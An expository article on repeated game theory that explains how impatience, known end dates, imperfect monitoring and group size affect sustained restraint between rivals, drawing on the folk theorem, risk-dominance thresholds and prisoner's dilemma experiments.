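# When repeated interaction fails to sustain cooperation: impatience, known endings and imperfect observation in competitive races

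## How repetition sustains cooperation, and what it assumes

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One of its branches, the theory of repeated games, deals with people, firms or states that face each other again and again. Its best-known result is that repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even for players who care only about themselves. For example, a state that breaks an arms limit gains at once, but it has to deal with the same rival next year. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, describes the theory as the benchmark for studying cooperation between parties with partly conflicting interests, from firms in a market to farmers on a common pasture. The theory also helps to explain why cooperation is harder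 when the parties are many or meet rarely, when the relationship is likely to end soon, and when each learns late what the others did.

### The game played once

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried it out on two colleagues in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story, in which each of two prisoners gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both confess.

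The same structure fits a competitive race. Two rivals simultaneously choose between restraint (keeping to a shared limit on speed or effort) and racing (breaking that limit). The first number in each cell of the table is the row player's payoff.

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Show restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Race | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival shows restraint, a player gets 5 by racing and 3 by showing restraint. If the rival races, the player gets 1 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. Racing is better in both cases, so it dominates restraint. Both players therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both showed restraint. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

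The payoffs represent everything a player cares about. If they measured only money, a player who also cared about the rival's income might hold back, but the payoffs would then be wrong because they left out that concern. A promise to show restraint also changes nothing unless a court or other authority can enforce it.

### What changes when the rivals meet again

Now the two rivals play this game round after round. Economists call the game played in each round the stage game. Wolitzky (2024) describes the usual baseline in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*. The players and the stage game stay the same, only the players' knowledge of the past links one round to the next, and each player tries to maximize their discounted sum of payoffs.

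The discount factor δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 today if it comes in the next round and 2.43 if it comes in the round after that. The discount factor can be below 1 because a player prefers to have things sooner or because the relationship may end before the next round, and both reasons have the same effect in the calculation. A player who values the next round at 95% of this one, and who sees a 10% chance after each round that no further round will come, has δ = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. John Nash already made this point in comments on a draft of Flood's report about the 1950 experiment.

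To compare long streams of payoffs with single rounds, economists use the average payoff

(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …),

where u₁ is the payoff in the first round, u₂ in the second, and so on. The factor 1 − δ puts the result back on the scale of the stage game. A player who gets 3 in every round has an average payoff of exactly 3, whatever δ is.

A strategy in the repeated game specifies a move for every possible history of play. According to Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, each player has over two billion strategies in only five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. One simple strategy, grim trigger, is enough to show how repetition works. A player who follows it shows restraint from the first round until either side races, and then races forever.

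Suppose both rivals follow grim trigger, and one of them considers racing in the current round. Racing yields 5 today instead of 3, a gain of 2. The rival sees the breach and races from the next round on. The first player's best response is to keep racing, which yields 1 per round instead of the 3 from continued restraint. The breach therefore gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round. At δ = 0.9, these losses add up to 18 in today's terms. For a player who hardly cares about the next round, they add up to almost nothing. The critical discount factor lies between these two cases, and below it grim trigger no longer deters racing. Delaying the breach does not change this, since the gain and the losses compare the same way in every round.

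Aumann (2005), in *War and Peace*, his Nobel lecture, therefore likens repetition to an enforcement mechanism. It takes the place of the missing court.

### Threats that a player would carry out

The argument rests on a threat, and a threat should deter nobody if the player who makes it would rather not carry it out. Aumann's example is a game between Rowena and Colin. Rowena chooses between an even division, which gives each player 10, and a greedy one, which gives her 100 and Colin 1. At the same time, Colin either acquiesces or punishes, and if he punishes, both get nothing. When they play every year, Colin can threaten to punish forever after the first greedy division. If Rowena believes him and is patient enough, she divides evenly, and the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if she is greedy anyway, punishing gives Colin 0 a year, while acquiescing would give him at least 1, so he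 would do better to back down.

The economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter standard that excludes such threats. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player gains by departing from the plan after any history, including histories that would never occur if everyone followed the plan. Grim trigger in the race meets this standard if the players are patient enough. After a breach, both players race under the plan. Against a rival who will race regardless, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0, so carrying out the threat is the better choice.

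Tit-for-tat, a gentler plan that starts with restraint and then copies the rival's last move, is generally not subgame perfect. It became famous when it won two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. After a single lapse, two players who both follow it take turns racing, and each averages about 2.5 per round over the long run. A patient victim would rather overlook the lapse than retaliate, because overlooking it yields 3 per round.

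### The folk theorem

Mutual restraint is only one of the outcomes that repetition can support. The folk theorem describes the rest in terms of feasible payoffs and minmax payoffs. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the stage game's outcomes produces it. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. In the race it is 1, because a rival who always races can keep a player from getting more than 1, and a player can guarantee at least 1 by always racing.

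Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that in an infinitely repeated game with two players, any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than the minmax payoff can be the average payoffs of a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the discount factor is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the pair. Achieving the pair exactly assumes that the players can tie their moves to a shared random draw. Without one, they can come as close to the pair as they like.

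In the race, 3 for each player is such a pair, and so is 4 for one and 1.5 for the other. Very patient players get roughly the second pair when one always shows restraint and the other races in every second round. The restrained player accepts 1.5 because the alternative is 1. The most lopsided arrangements give one player almost 4⅓ and the other barely more than 1. Repetition can therefore sustain a good deal of exploitation as well as fair restraint.

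The theorem got its name because game theorists in the 1950s believed it before anyone had published a general proof. Nash, commenting on Flood's draft, had already described grim trigger and identified it as an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1956 that many agreements hold only because a breach would destroy valuable opportunities for later agreement. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed the idea in their 1957 textbook. In 1959 Aumann gave a precise and general result for players who care only about their long-run average payoff and do not discount the future. His equilibria could still rest on threats like Colin's.

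Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, covered the case where players discount future payoffs. His punishment is a permanent return to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, which is credible because no player gains by deviating from it alone. If players are patient enough, this threat can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than that equilibrium does. This result is the full folk theorem for the race, which is a prisoner's dilemma. As Manea (2016) points out in *Repeated Games*, the prisoner's dilemma has an equilibrium that holds everyone to the minmax payoff, so no harsher punishment exists. Other games allow harsher punishments. For example, firms that compete by choosing how much to produce can flood the market and push a cheat's profits below the ordinary competitive level, at a cost to themselves.

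Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, showed in 1976 that players would carry out their threats to punish a breach if nobody discounts future payoffs. Punishment lasts just long enough to cancel the gain from the breach, and anyone who fails to punish becomes the next target. Aumann compares this to a speeding driver who doesn't offer a policeman a bribe for fear that the policeman will report it, while the policeman would refuse one for fear that the driver will report him.

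Fudenberg and Maskin found that this chain can break if players discount the future even slightly. In their example, punishing hurts the punisher more than the victim, so each further level of threats has to be harsher than the last. Discounting limits how harsh a punishment can be, because players give almost no weight to its later rounds. Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players is simpler. After any breach, both sides hold each other to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds and then go back to cooperating. A breach during the punishment restarts the count.

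With three or more players, mutual punishment of this kind may be impossible, so Fudenberg and Maskin instead use strategies that give punishers a small lasting bonus. This requires that players' payoffs can vary independently. In one of their examples, all three players always receive the same payoff, so nobody can reward a punisher without also rewarding the player who deviated. The minmax payoff in that game is 0, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives a player less than ¼ at any discount factor below 1.

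### Possible is not the same as likely

The folk theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it gives no reason to expect that equilibrium over another. If one rival races in every round regardless of the past, the other can do no better than to race in every round too, however patient the two are. Permanent racing is therefore always a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated race. Rasmusen concludes that it is meaningless to say that some behaviour arises in a perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game, since practically any behaviour does. Wolitzky notes that analysts sometimes assume, without saying so, that players will coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium when one exists.

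A small calculation makes the difficulty concrete. Let each rival choose once and for all between grim trigger and racing in every round, with δ = 0.9. The average payoffs are:

| | Rival follows grim trigger | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| Follow grim trigger | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.4 |
| Always race | 1.4, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

Racing no longer dominates, because each side now does better by matching the other's plan, whether that is grim trigger or racing. The dilemma has become a problem of trust. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of Schelling's work describes a similar case, in which two generals both want peace but will each prepare for war if they suspect the other is doing so.

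How much trust the players need depends on δ. At δ = 0.9, grim trigger is the better choice for anyone who sees more than about a 6% chance that the rival has chosen it too, because a player who holds back alone does badly for only one round. At δ = 0.6, that chance has to exceed 50%. Patient rivals should therefore risk fairly little by trying restraint, at least when these are the only two plans available. Real players have many more plans to choose from and must guess which one the other has in mind.

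Early experiments had mixed results. Two colleagues of Flood and Dresher played a hundred rounds and did not settle on constant defection. In the following decade, other researchers reported so little cooperation that the evidence seemed not to support Luce and Raiffa's conjecture that reasonable people will cooperate if the game goes on. Lave (1960) reported more cooperation in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* and attributed the conflicting results to differences in technique between economists and psychologists.

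### What the argument takes for granted

Repetition makes cooperation possible only under certain assumptions, four of which matter most for races. Players must be patient, or the endless later losses will matter less to them than today's gain from defecting.

The players must also not know of a last round, because nobody can punish a breach that happens there. Cooperation can still be sustained in a game that will eventually end. Rasmusen contrasts a constant chance of ending, under which the expected time left is the same after a thousand rounds as at the start, with a date by which the game must be over, under which the time left shrinks to zero.

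The grim-trigger argument assumes that players see each other's actions promptly and correctly, an ideal case economists call perfect monitoring. The losses from a breach begin tomorrow only because the rival notices it today, and restraint keeps yielding 3 only if the rival never mistakes it for racing. In practice, a firm may see only a market price, which falls when a competitor cheats but also when demand is weak.

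Finally, the stage game has to stay the same from round to round. In the running example, the payoffs are always 3, 1, 5 and 0, whatever happened before, so a player who raced in one round starts the next round with no lead over the rival and fully exposed to punishment. In many real races, racing in one round leaves a player ahead in the next, and a big enough lead can put that player out of the rival's reach before any punishment begins.

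## Impatience: when the future weighs too little

Grim trigger deters racing only if δ is high enough. How high it must be depends on the payoffs of the stage game.

### The critical discount factor

Game theorists label these payoffs with letters. In the running example, T (temptation) is the 5 a player gets for racing alone, R (reward) is the 3 each gets when both hold back, P (punishment) is the 1 each gets when both race, and S (the "sucker's payoff") is the 0 a player gets for holding back alone.

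Suppose the rival follows grim trigger. A player who keeps showing restraint gets R in every round, so the average payoff is R. A player who races gets T once and P in every later round. In the average payoff, the first round has a weight of 1 − δ and all later rounds together have a weight of δ. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing if

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP.

Rearranging gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, and so

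δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running example, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. At this value, a breach gains 2 today, and the discounted losses are 1 in the next round, 1/2 in the one after, 1/4 after that and so on, which also add up to 2.

Since no punishment in a prisoner's dilemma is harsher than permanent racing, no other strategy can sustain restraint in every round at a lower δ. Less patient rivals may still manage a weaker arrangement, such as taking turns racing, with permanent racing as the punishment for racing out of turn. The player whose turn it is to hold back gets 0 now, 5 in the next round and continues to alternate between the two, for an average of 5δ/(1 + δ). Racing out of turn gives an average of 1. Taking turns is therefore an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/4, although both players would prefer steady restraint if they were patient enough and had to start by holding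 back.

### Why a player may be impatient

A firm that faces no risk and can borrow freely at an interest rate r values next year's profit at 1/(1 + r) of this year's, according to Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission on how firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. A critical discount factor of 1/2 therefore corresponds to an interest rate of 100% between rounds. Rasmusen gets the same figure in his own example and concludes that only extremely impatient players would find a breach very tempting. At an interest rate of 5% a year, rivals in the running example could sustain restraint even if they met only once every 14 years.

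Rare meetings matter more when cooperation requires more patience. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government has bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion between suppliers. Bulk buying makes each contract more valuable and postpones the next chance to punish a firm that undercuts the others. A delay before rivals notice a breach also postpones punishment.

The risk that the relationship ends can reduce δ far more than interest does. If d is the part of δ that reflects time preference, and ρ (rho) is the chance that the player will be gone before the next round, then δ = (1 − ρ)d. With d = 0.95, restraint in the running example remains worthwhile until the risk exceeds about 47% per round. The risk may come from bankruptcy, replacement by a newcomer or loss of office. A head of government with d = 0.95 who has an even chance of losing office before the next round has δ = 0.475.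 If this leader doesn't care what happens under a successor, racing is the better choice, even though the state will face the same rival for decades.

In one of Ivaldi and colleagues' examples, two firms share a market until an outsider with a superior product drives both out. If this happens with probability ρ in each period, the firms need d ≥ 1/(2(1 − ρ)) to sustain a high price. A 30% risk raises the minimum d from 0.5 to 0.71. The minimum is the same if one of the two firms makes a breakthrough and eliminates the other, because in this example undercutting a rival today doesn't affect which firm makes the breakthrough. If racing today improves a player's chance of winning permanently, patience can make racing more attractive.

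The condition must hold for each player separately, so one impatient rival is enough to break an equal arrangement. An unequal one may still work if the more patient player accepts a smaller share. When two firms compete on price, a firm with a share s of the market needs a discount factor δ of at least 1 − s to cooperate. A firm with δ = 0.4 will therefore cooperate if it gets at least 60% of the market. Its partner, left with at most 40%, needs a δ of at least 0.6.

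### More rivals and larger temptations

More competitors also make price collusion harder. Suppose n firms sell the same product at the same cost and share a collusive profit π equally. Each gets π/n per period. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole π once, after which a permanent price war reduces everyone's profit to zero. Colluding is worth (π/n)/(1 − δ), so it is at least as good as undercutting if

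δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold discount factor is 1/2 for two firms, 2/3 for three and 0.9 for ten. If all firms have a discount factor of 0.6, two of them can sustain the monopoly price, but three have to sell at cost. With more firms, each starts with a smaller share, so it has less to lose from a price war and more to gain from undercutting.

Larger groups do not always need more patience to sustain cooperation. In some standard models of competition they need less, as Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) point out in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*. The effect of an extra rival depends on how it changes the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment.

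The temptation to defect can also vary over time. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied tacitly colluding firms that face changing demand and see its current level before they set prices. In a boom, a firm that undercuts the others captures an unusually large market. Its punishment, the loss of future collusive profits, is no larger than usual because those profits depend on average demand. If the boom is strong enough, the firms cannot sustain the monopoly price.

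In the working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), firms can still avoid a breakdown when demand is very high by cutting their prices together, just enough to make undercutting unprofitable. The stronger the boom, the lower the price has to be. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so the "price war" is not a punishment. But if the firms can choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive price, they stop colluding until demand falls again.

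The same reasoning applies to a race with a one-off temptation. In the running example, the later losses from a breach add up to 2δ/(1 − δ), or 18 at δ = 0.9. Restraint survives unless the payoff from racing alone rises from 5 to more than 21 for a round. At δ = 0.6 the loss is only 3, and any payoff above 6 breaks restraint. A small temporary rise in the payoff can therefore break restraint between rivals who are barely patient enough to sustain it in ordinary rounds. They might preserve some restraint by loosening the limit for that round, as the firms do with their prices.

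The evidence for price wars in booms is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner note that American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s fought price wars when demand was high, and that cement prices tended to fall in booms. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* reports little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions across a broader set of US manufacturing industries. But prices moved more strongly against the business cycle in industries with high profit margins, as the model predicts.

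### Why passing the threshold is not enough

The critical discount factor does not depend on S, the payoff of a player who holds back while the rival races. The derivation assumes that the rival follows grim trigger, so this outcome never occurs. A player who doubts that the rival follows grim trigger also has to consider S.

Spagnolo and Blonski, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, took this into account with a concept from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called risk dominance. Of two strategies, the risk-dominant one is the better choice for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to choose either. For grim trigger and permanent racing, the average payoffs are:

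- R for grim trigger against grim trigger;
- (1 − δ)S + δP for grim trigger against permanent racing;
- (1 − δ)T + δP for permanent racing against grim trigger;
- P for permanent racing against permanent racing.

With a 50:50 belief, grim trigger is at least as good if the sum of the first two payoffs is at least the sum of the last two:

R + (1 − δ)S + δP ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP + P.

The terms δP cancel, which leaves R − P ≥ (1 − δ)(T − S), and so

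δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

In the running example, this threshold is 1 − 2/5 = 3/5. When the discount factor is between 1/2 and 3/5, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to show restraint or race should race.

The gap between the two thresholds grows with the harm to a player who holds back alone. If S were −4 instead of 0, the ordinary threshold would stay at 1/2, but the stricter one would rise to 0.78. If S were almost as high as P, the two thresholds would be nearly equal. Rivals can therefore make restraint safer by limiting the damage from a first betrayal, even if they can't make anyone more patient or reduce the gain from cheating.

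The 50:50 belief is only a convention, but Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the stricter threshold from a set of axioms instead. It predicted cooperation well in their experiment.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters can't make people play forever, so after each round a computer decides at random whether the game continues. The players know the probability that it will, which serves as δ. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found that games with this random ending produced more cooperation than games of the same expected length with a fixed number of rounds.

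Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, used this method with 266 students at New York University. They set δ at 1/2 or 3/4 and the payoff from mutual cooperation at 32, 40 or 48 points. The other payoffs were fixed at 50 for cheating a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating alone. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games under a single combination of δ and payoffs, with a new randomly chosen partner for each game.

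The table shows how often students cooperated in the first round, across all games. "Trust needed" is the chance of meeting a grim-trigger player above which grim trigger is the better choice.

| δ | Payoff from mutual cooperation | Ordinary threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Trust needed | First-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | Never enough | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 72% | 19% |
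| 1/2 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 38% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 81% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 27% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 16% | 85% |

A higher δ raised cooperation at every payoff level, but only after students had gained experience. In their first game, students in the middle payoff condition cooperated less at δ = 3/4 (37%) than at δ = 1/2 (54%).

The differences between the groups grew with experience. When δ was below the ordinary threshold, first-round cooperation fell from 29% in games that began within the first ten rounds of a session to under 6% in games that began about a hundred rounds later. When δ passed only the ordinary threshold, cooperation fell from 31% to 22%. When δ passed both thresholds, it rose from 47% to 71%, although in three of the nine sessions cooperation was lower in the last game than in the first.

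The trust a player needs explains cooperation better than the distance between δ and the ordinary threshold does. With δ = 1/2 and a payoff of 48, δ exceeds that threshold by 0.42. With δ = 3/4 and a payoff of 40, it exceeds it by only 0.35, yet students needed less trust and cooperated much more. Students were also more likely to start a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so and, in most conditions, if the previous game had lasted long. An unlucky run of early partners can therefore push a group towards defection.

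The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; final version 2018) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of δ and payoffs. By the seventh game, first-round cooperation averaged 14% where δ was below the ordinary threshold and 49% where it was at or above it. For the risk-dominance threshold, the figures were 16% and 56%. Most of the participants came from experiments that Dal Bó or Fréchette helped run, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

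The pooled data also help explain why early experiments found so little effect of repetition. In 1978, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan raised the chance of another round from about 10% to 90%, and first-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36%. Their participants played one repeated game under each condition. For the same payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that cooperation rises from 49% to 62% in the first game, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth. Rivals in a race for a new technology may get only one such game, so first-game results may be the better guide to their behaviour.

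Neither threshold guarantees cooperation. At δ = 0.875, cooperation reached 86% under one set of payoffs and only about a third under another, although δ passed both thresholds in each case. The two sets differed mainly in the loss from cooperating alone. Blonski and colleagues ran a treatment that shows the effect of this loss even more clearly. On the scale of the running example, its payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −15. The ordinary threshold was still 1/2, but the risk-dominance threshold was 0.9. With δ at 3/4, very few people cooperated.

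Larger groups need more trust even if the ordinary threshold stays the same. If each of the other players is equally likely to choose grim trigger or permanent racing, the chance that they all choose grim trigger halves with each additional player. Martínez-Martínez and Normann derived the corresponding risk-dominance threshold for groups in which a player's payoff depends on the share of others who cooperate. With the running example's payoffs, this risk-dominance threshold is 0.6 for two players, 0.75 for three, 0.86 for four and 0.99 for nine.

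The experimenters varied the group size but kept the ordinary threshold constant. The discount factor exceeded both thresholds in every group. Cooperation nevertheless fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine, and groups of four or more rarely achieved full cooperation. In other sessions, participants could choose any level between full cooperation and full defection. They cooperated much less than when they could choose only the two extremes, even though the intermediate levels might have let them build trust gradually.

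These participants could not talk to each other. When players can communicate before choosing their strategies, both thresholds may be wrong. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) proposed a different critical discount factor for this case. This factor correctly predicted how cooperation changed in experiments where the two usual thresholds predicted otherwise.

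## A known ending: how cooperation unravels from the last round

The thresholds for δ in the previous section assume that there may always be another round. If the rivals know which round is the last, restraint can collapse no matter how patient they are.

### Three rounds, solved backwards

Suppose the race lasts three rounds, both rivals know this, and neither discounts the future (δ = 1). Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting with the last round and working back to the first.

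Round 3 is the last, so neither rival can reward or punish the other afterwards. They are playing the stage game once, so both race and get 1 each, whatever happened before.

In round 2, each player knows that round 3 will bring 1 in any case. Adding 1 to every payoff doesn't change which action is better, so both race again. In round 1, each player can count on 2 from the remaining rounds, and the totals for the whole game are:

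| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Show restraint | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| Race | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

Racing is still the better choice for each rival, whatever the other does. Both therefore race in all three rounds and get 3 each, although they would have got 9 each if both had shown restraint throughout. By the same argument, they would get 300 each instead of 900 in a game of 300 rounds.

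Cooperation still unravels without the requirement of subgame perfection. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, point out that no Nash equilibrium can have a last round in which someone cooperates with positive probability. A player who held back in that round could race instead and gain at once. The rival could only respond by racing in the later rounds, which both players would do anyway.

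Backward induction requires the players to know a good deal about each other. To race in round 3, a player only has to be rational. To conclude in round 2 that restraint will earn nothing later, a player must also know that the rival is rational and knows that round 3 is the last. In round 1, each must also know that the other knows this. A game of a hundred rounds needs 99 such layers. Game theorists usually supply them all by assuming that the players' rationality and the final round are common knowledge, which means that both players know these facts, both know that both know them, and so on without end. The players must also keep these beliefs after a surprise. If one player shows restraint in round 1, which the argument rules out, the other must still expect racing from then on.

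### An uncertain end can unravel too

Uncertainty about when the race will end doesn't sustain restraint if the players share knowledge of a latest possible date. Suppose the race has a 90% chance of continuing after each round but can't go beyond round 20. If round 20 comes, both players race in it. They therefore have no future cooperation to protect in round 19, whether or not round 20 takes place, so they race then too. As before, the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. This example assumes that the latest date is set from outside, and a race that ends because one player wins raises further problems.

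A lasting drop in δ can have the same effect as a last round. Suppose both rivals know that δ will fall from 0.9 to 0.4 after round 50 and stay there. Steady restraint is then impossible after the drop, because it requires a δ of at least 1/2. If both rivals race in every round after the drop, round 50 is in effect the last round, and restraint unravels backward from there. But they could instead take turns racing after the drop, which requires a δ of only 1/4, and the threat of losing that arrangement could support restraint in the earlier rounds.

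If the discount factor δ stays below 1/5, no arrangement can sustain cooperation. A player who holds back loses at least 1 today. Compared with permanent racing, the two players together can gain at most 4 in each later round, and with δ this low, all these gains are worth less than 1 today. According to Salmi's *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (2024), Douglas Bernheim and Aniruddha Dasgupta showed in 1995 that if players can adjust their restraint finely, some cooperation can survive even if δ falls towards zero, as long as it does not fall too fast.

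### A last round that can still punish

Unravelling starts because the last round has only one possible outcome. Suppose each rival can also sabotage the other. If both do, each gets −2. If only one does, the saboteur gets 0 and the other gets −3. The stage game now has two equilibria, mutual racing and mutual sabotage.

In a two-round game, the rivals can agree to show restraint in round 1. They also agree to race in round 2 if both showed restraint, and to sabotage each other otherwise. A player who breaks the agreement in round 1 gains 2 in that round but loses 3 in round 2. Each player would carry out the threat because sabotage is the best response to sabotage.

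Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna generalised this idea in 1985. As Milchtaich and Weiss summarise the result, if each player has two stage-game equilibria with different payoffs, a long but finite game can come close to almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows. Games with more than two players need a further condition. The prisoner's dilemma does not qualify because its only equilibrium gives every player just the minmax payoff.

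A history of restraint could also weaken the players' desire to defect in the last round. Milchtaich and Weiss study players who find defection less attractive the longer they have cooperated, for example because betraying an old partner troubles their conscience. If this effect is strong enough, nobody wants to defect at the end. Cooperation can still break down in the middle rounds, when defection is still tempting and fewer rounds remain to punish it than at the start.

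### Small gains and short memories

In 1980, the economist Roy Radner proposed that players might settle for a strategy that is almost as good as the best response. If both rivals follow grim trigger for 100 rounds, either can gain at most 2 by deviating, by racing in the last round. This is 0.02 per round, and a player who ignores such small gains has no reason to deviate.

The gain per remaining round is larger near the end, because fewer rounds remain. Suppose the players reconsider in every round and ignore gains of up to 0.1 per remaining round. They can then plan to race only in the last 19 rounds, because starting one round earlier, with 20 rounds to go, would gain 2, or exactly 0.1 per round. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they would show restraint in the first 981.

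Limits on memory can also stop the unravelling. Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that writing out the number of strategies in a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. He therefore limits players to strategies that a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states can carry out. The machine's current state determines its action, and that state and the rival's action together determine its next state.

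A machine playing grim trigger needs two states, one for restraint and one for racing. In the running example, the only profitable deviation is to race only in the last round. The machine observes the same thing every round while its rival shows restraint, so it has to count rounds, which takes n states in a game of n rounds. If both players' machines have at least two states but fewer than n, mutual grim trigger is an equilibrium. Neyman proved in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that even very large limits on complexity can allow cooperation. But real rivals can usually keep track of the date, so for them this explanation depends on how complicated a plan they can follow, not just on whether they can count rounds.

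### When the players don't share the same knowledge of the end

Each player can know a round by which the game must end without any such round being common knowledge. The experiment in *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) created this situation by telling one player the true number of rounds and the other that number minus five. A player who hears "20" knows that the game will last 20 or 25 rounds. If it lasts 25, the rival has heard "25" and thinks that 30 is possible, and a rival who had heard "30" would think that 35 is possible.

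Neyman showed in *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999) that cooperation needs very little uncertainty of this kind. In his construction, the players always know the number of rounds T to within a fixed margin. With probability 1 − ε, they know it exactly, and their knowledge of each other's knowledge goes about εT layers deep. For T = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is ten layers. Backward induction requires far more layers, so cooperation is still possible. Milchtaich and Weiss add that such a construction must leave some chance, however small, that the game goes on for an arbitrarily long time, because otherwise the players would again share a latest possible end date.

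Salmi studies partners who each know when they themselves will leave but not when the other will. The game ends as soon as one of them leaves. Each partner stays for another round with probability s, independently of the other. Suppose each player in the running example follows a trigger strategy, showing restraint until their own last round and then racing.

A player with two rounds left knows the game is almost over, but the rival probably doesn't. Holding back now loses the player at most 2, and it brings 5 instead of 1 in the next round if the rival is still there and not yet in their own last round, which has probability s². So restraint is worthwhile if s² is at least 1/2. In Salmi's own game, cooperating lowers the player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, and the exact condition is s² ≥ c/b. The condition would be the same if the partners did not know their own leaving dates,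 but cooperation would be impossible if both dates were public.

Cooperation is harder to sustain if a single event, such as the end of a big contract, could make both partners leave together. Let α be the probability that their departure dates are the same. The simple trigger strategy can then work only if α is below (b − c)/(b + c), or 1/3 when b is twice c. Above that level, a player near the end thinks the partner is too likely to be near the end as well. Salmi proves that a more complicated equilibrium still exists for any α below 1, in which the partners cooperate for a long time and then begin to defect at random as their own dates approach. When departures are rare enough, average payoffs come close to those of full cooperation. She therefore suggests that organisations facing a restructuring may do better to tell employees privately than to announce it publicly.

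### Doubt about the rival

Even if the last round is common knowledge, a player may not be sure that the rival is purely selfish. Take a race of two rounds in which the rival plays tit-for-tat with probability q and otherwise races in both rounds. The player should race in round 2 in any case, so the choice is between two plans:

| Plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against a rival who always races |
|---|---|---|
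| Restraint, then race | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Race twice | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Restraint in the first round is at least as good as the alternative if 8q + (1 − q) ≥ 6q + 2(1 − q), which simplifies to q ≥ 1/3.

With more rounds, a much smaller doubt is enough to make restraint worthwhile. Suppose the cooperative kind of rival now follows grim trigger, since tit-for-tat would let a player race once and then return to cooperation. Trying restraint still risks a loss of only 1, because a player whose rival races in round 1 can race from then on. If the rival is cooperative, restraint gains 2 in every round but one. In a game of n rounds, restraint therefore beats constant racing if q is at least 1/(2n − 1), which is about 5% for ten rounds and 0.5% for a hundred.

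A selfish rival has a reason to imitate a cooperative one. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) analysed a game in which the first player sees a small chance that the second can only play tit-for-tat. If the second player is in fact selfish and departs from tit-for-tat even once, the first learns this, and both defect until the end. When many rounds remain, the selfish player would lose more from the end of cooperation than it would gain from one defection. It therefore plays tit-for-tat too, and the first player benefits from cooperating with either kind of rival.

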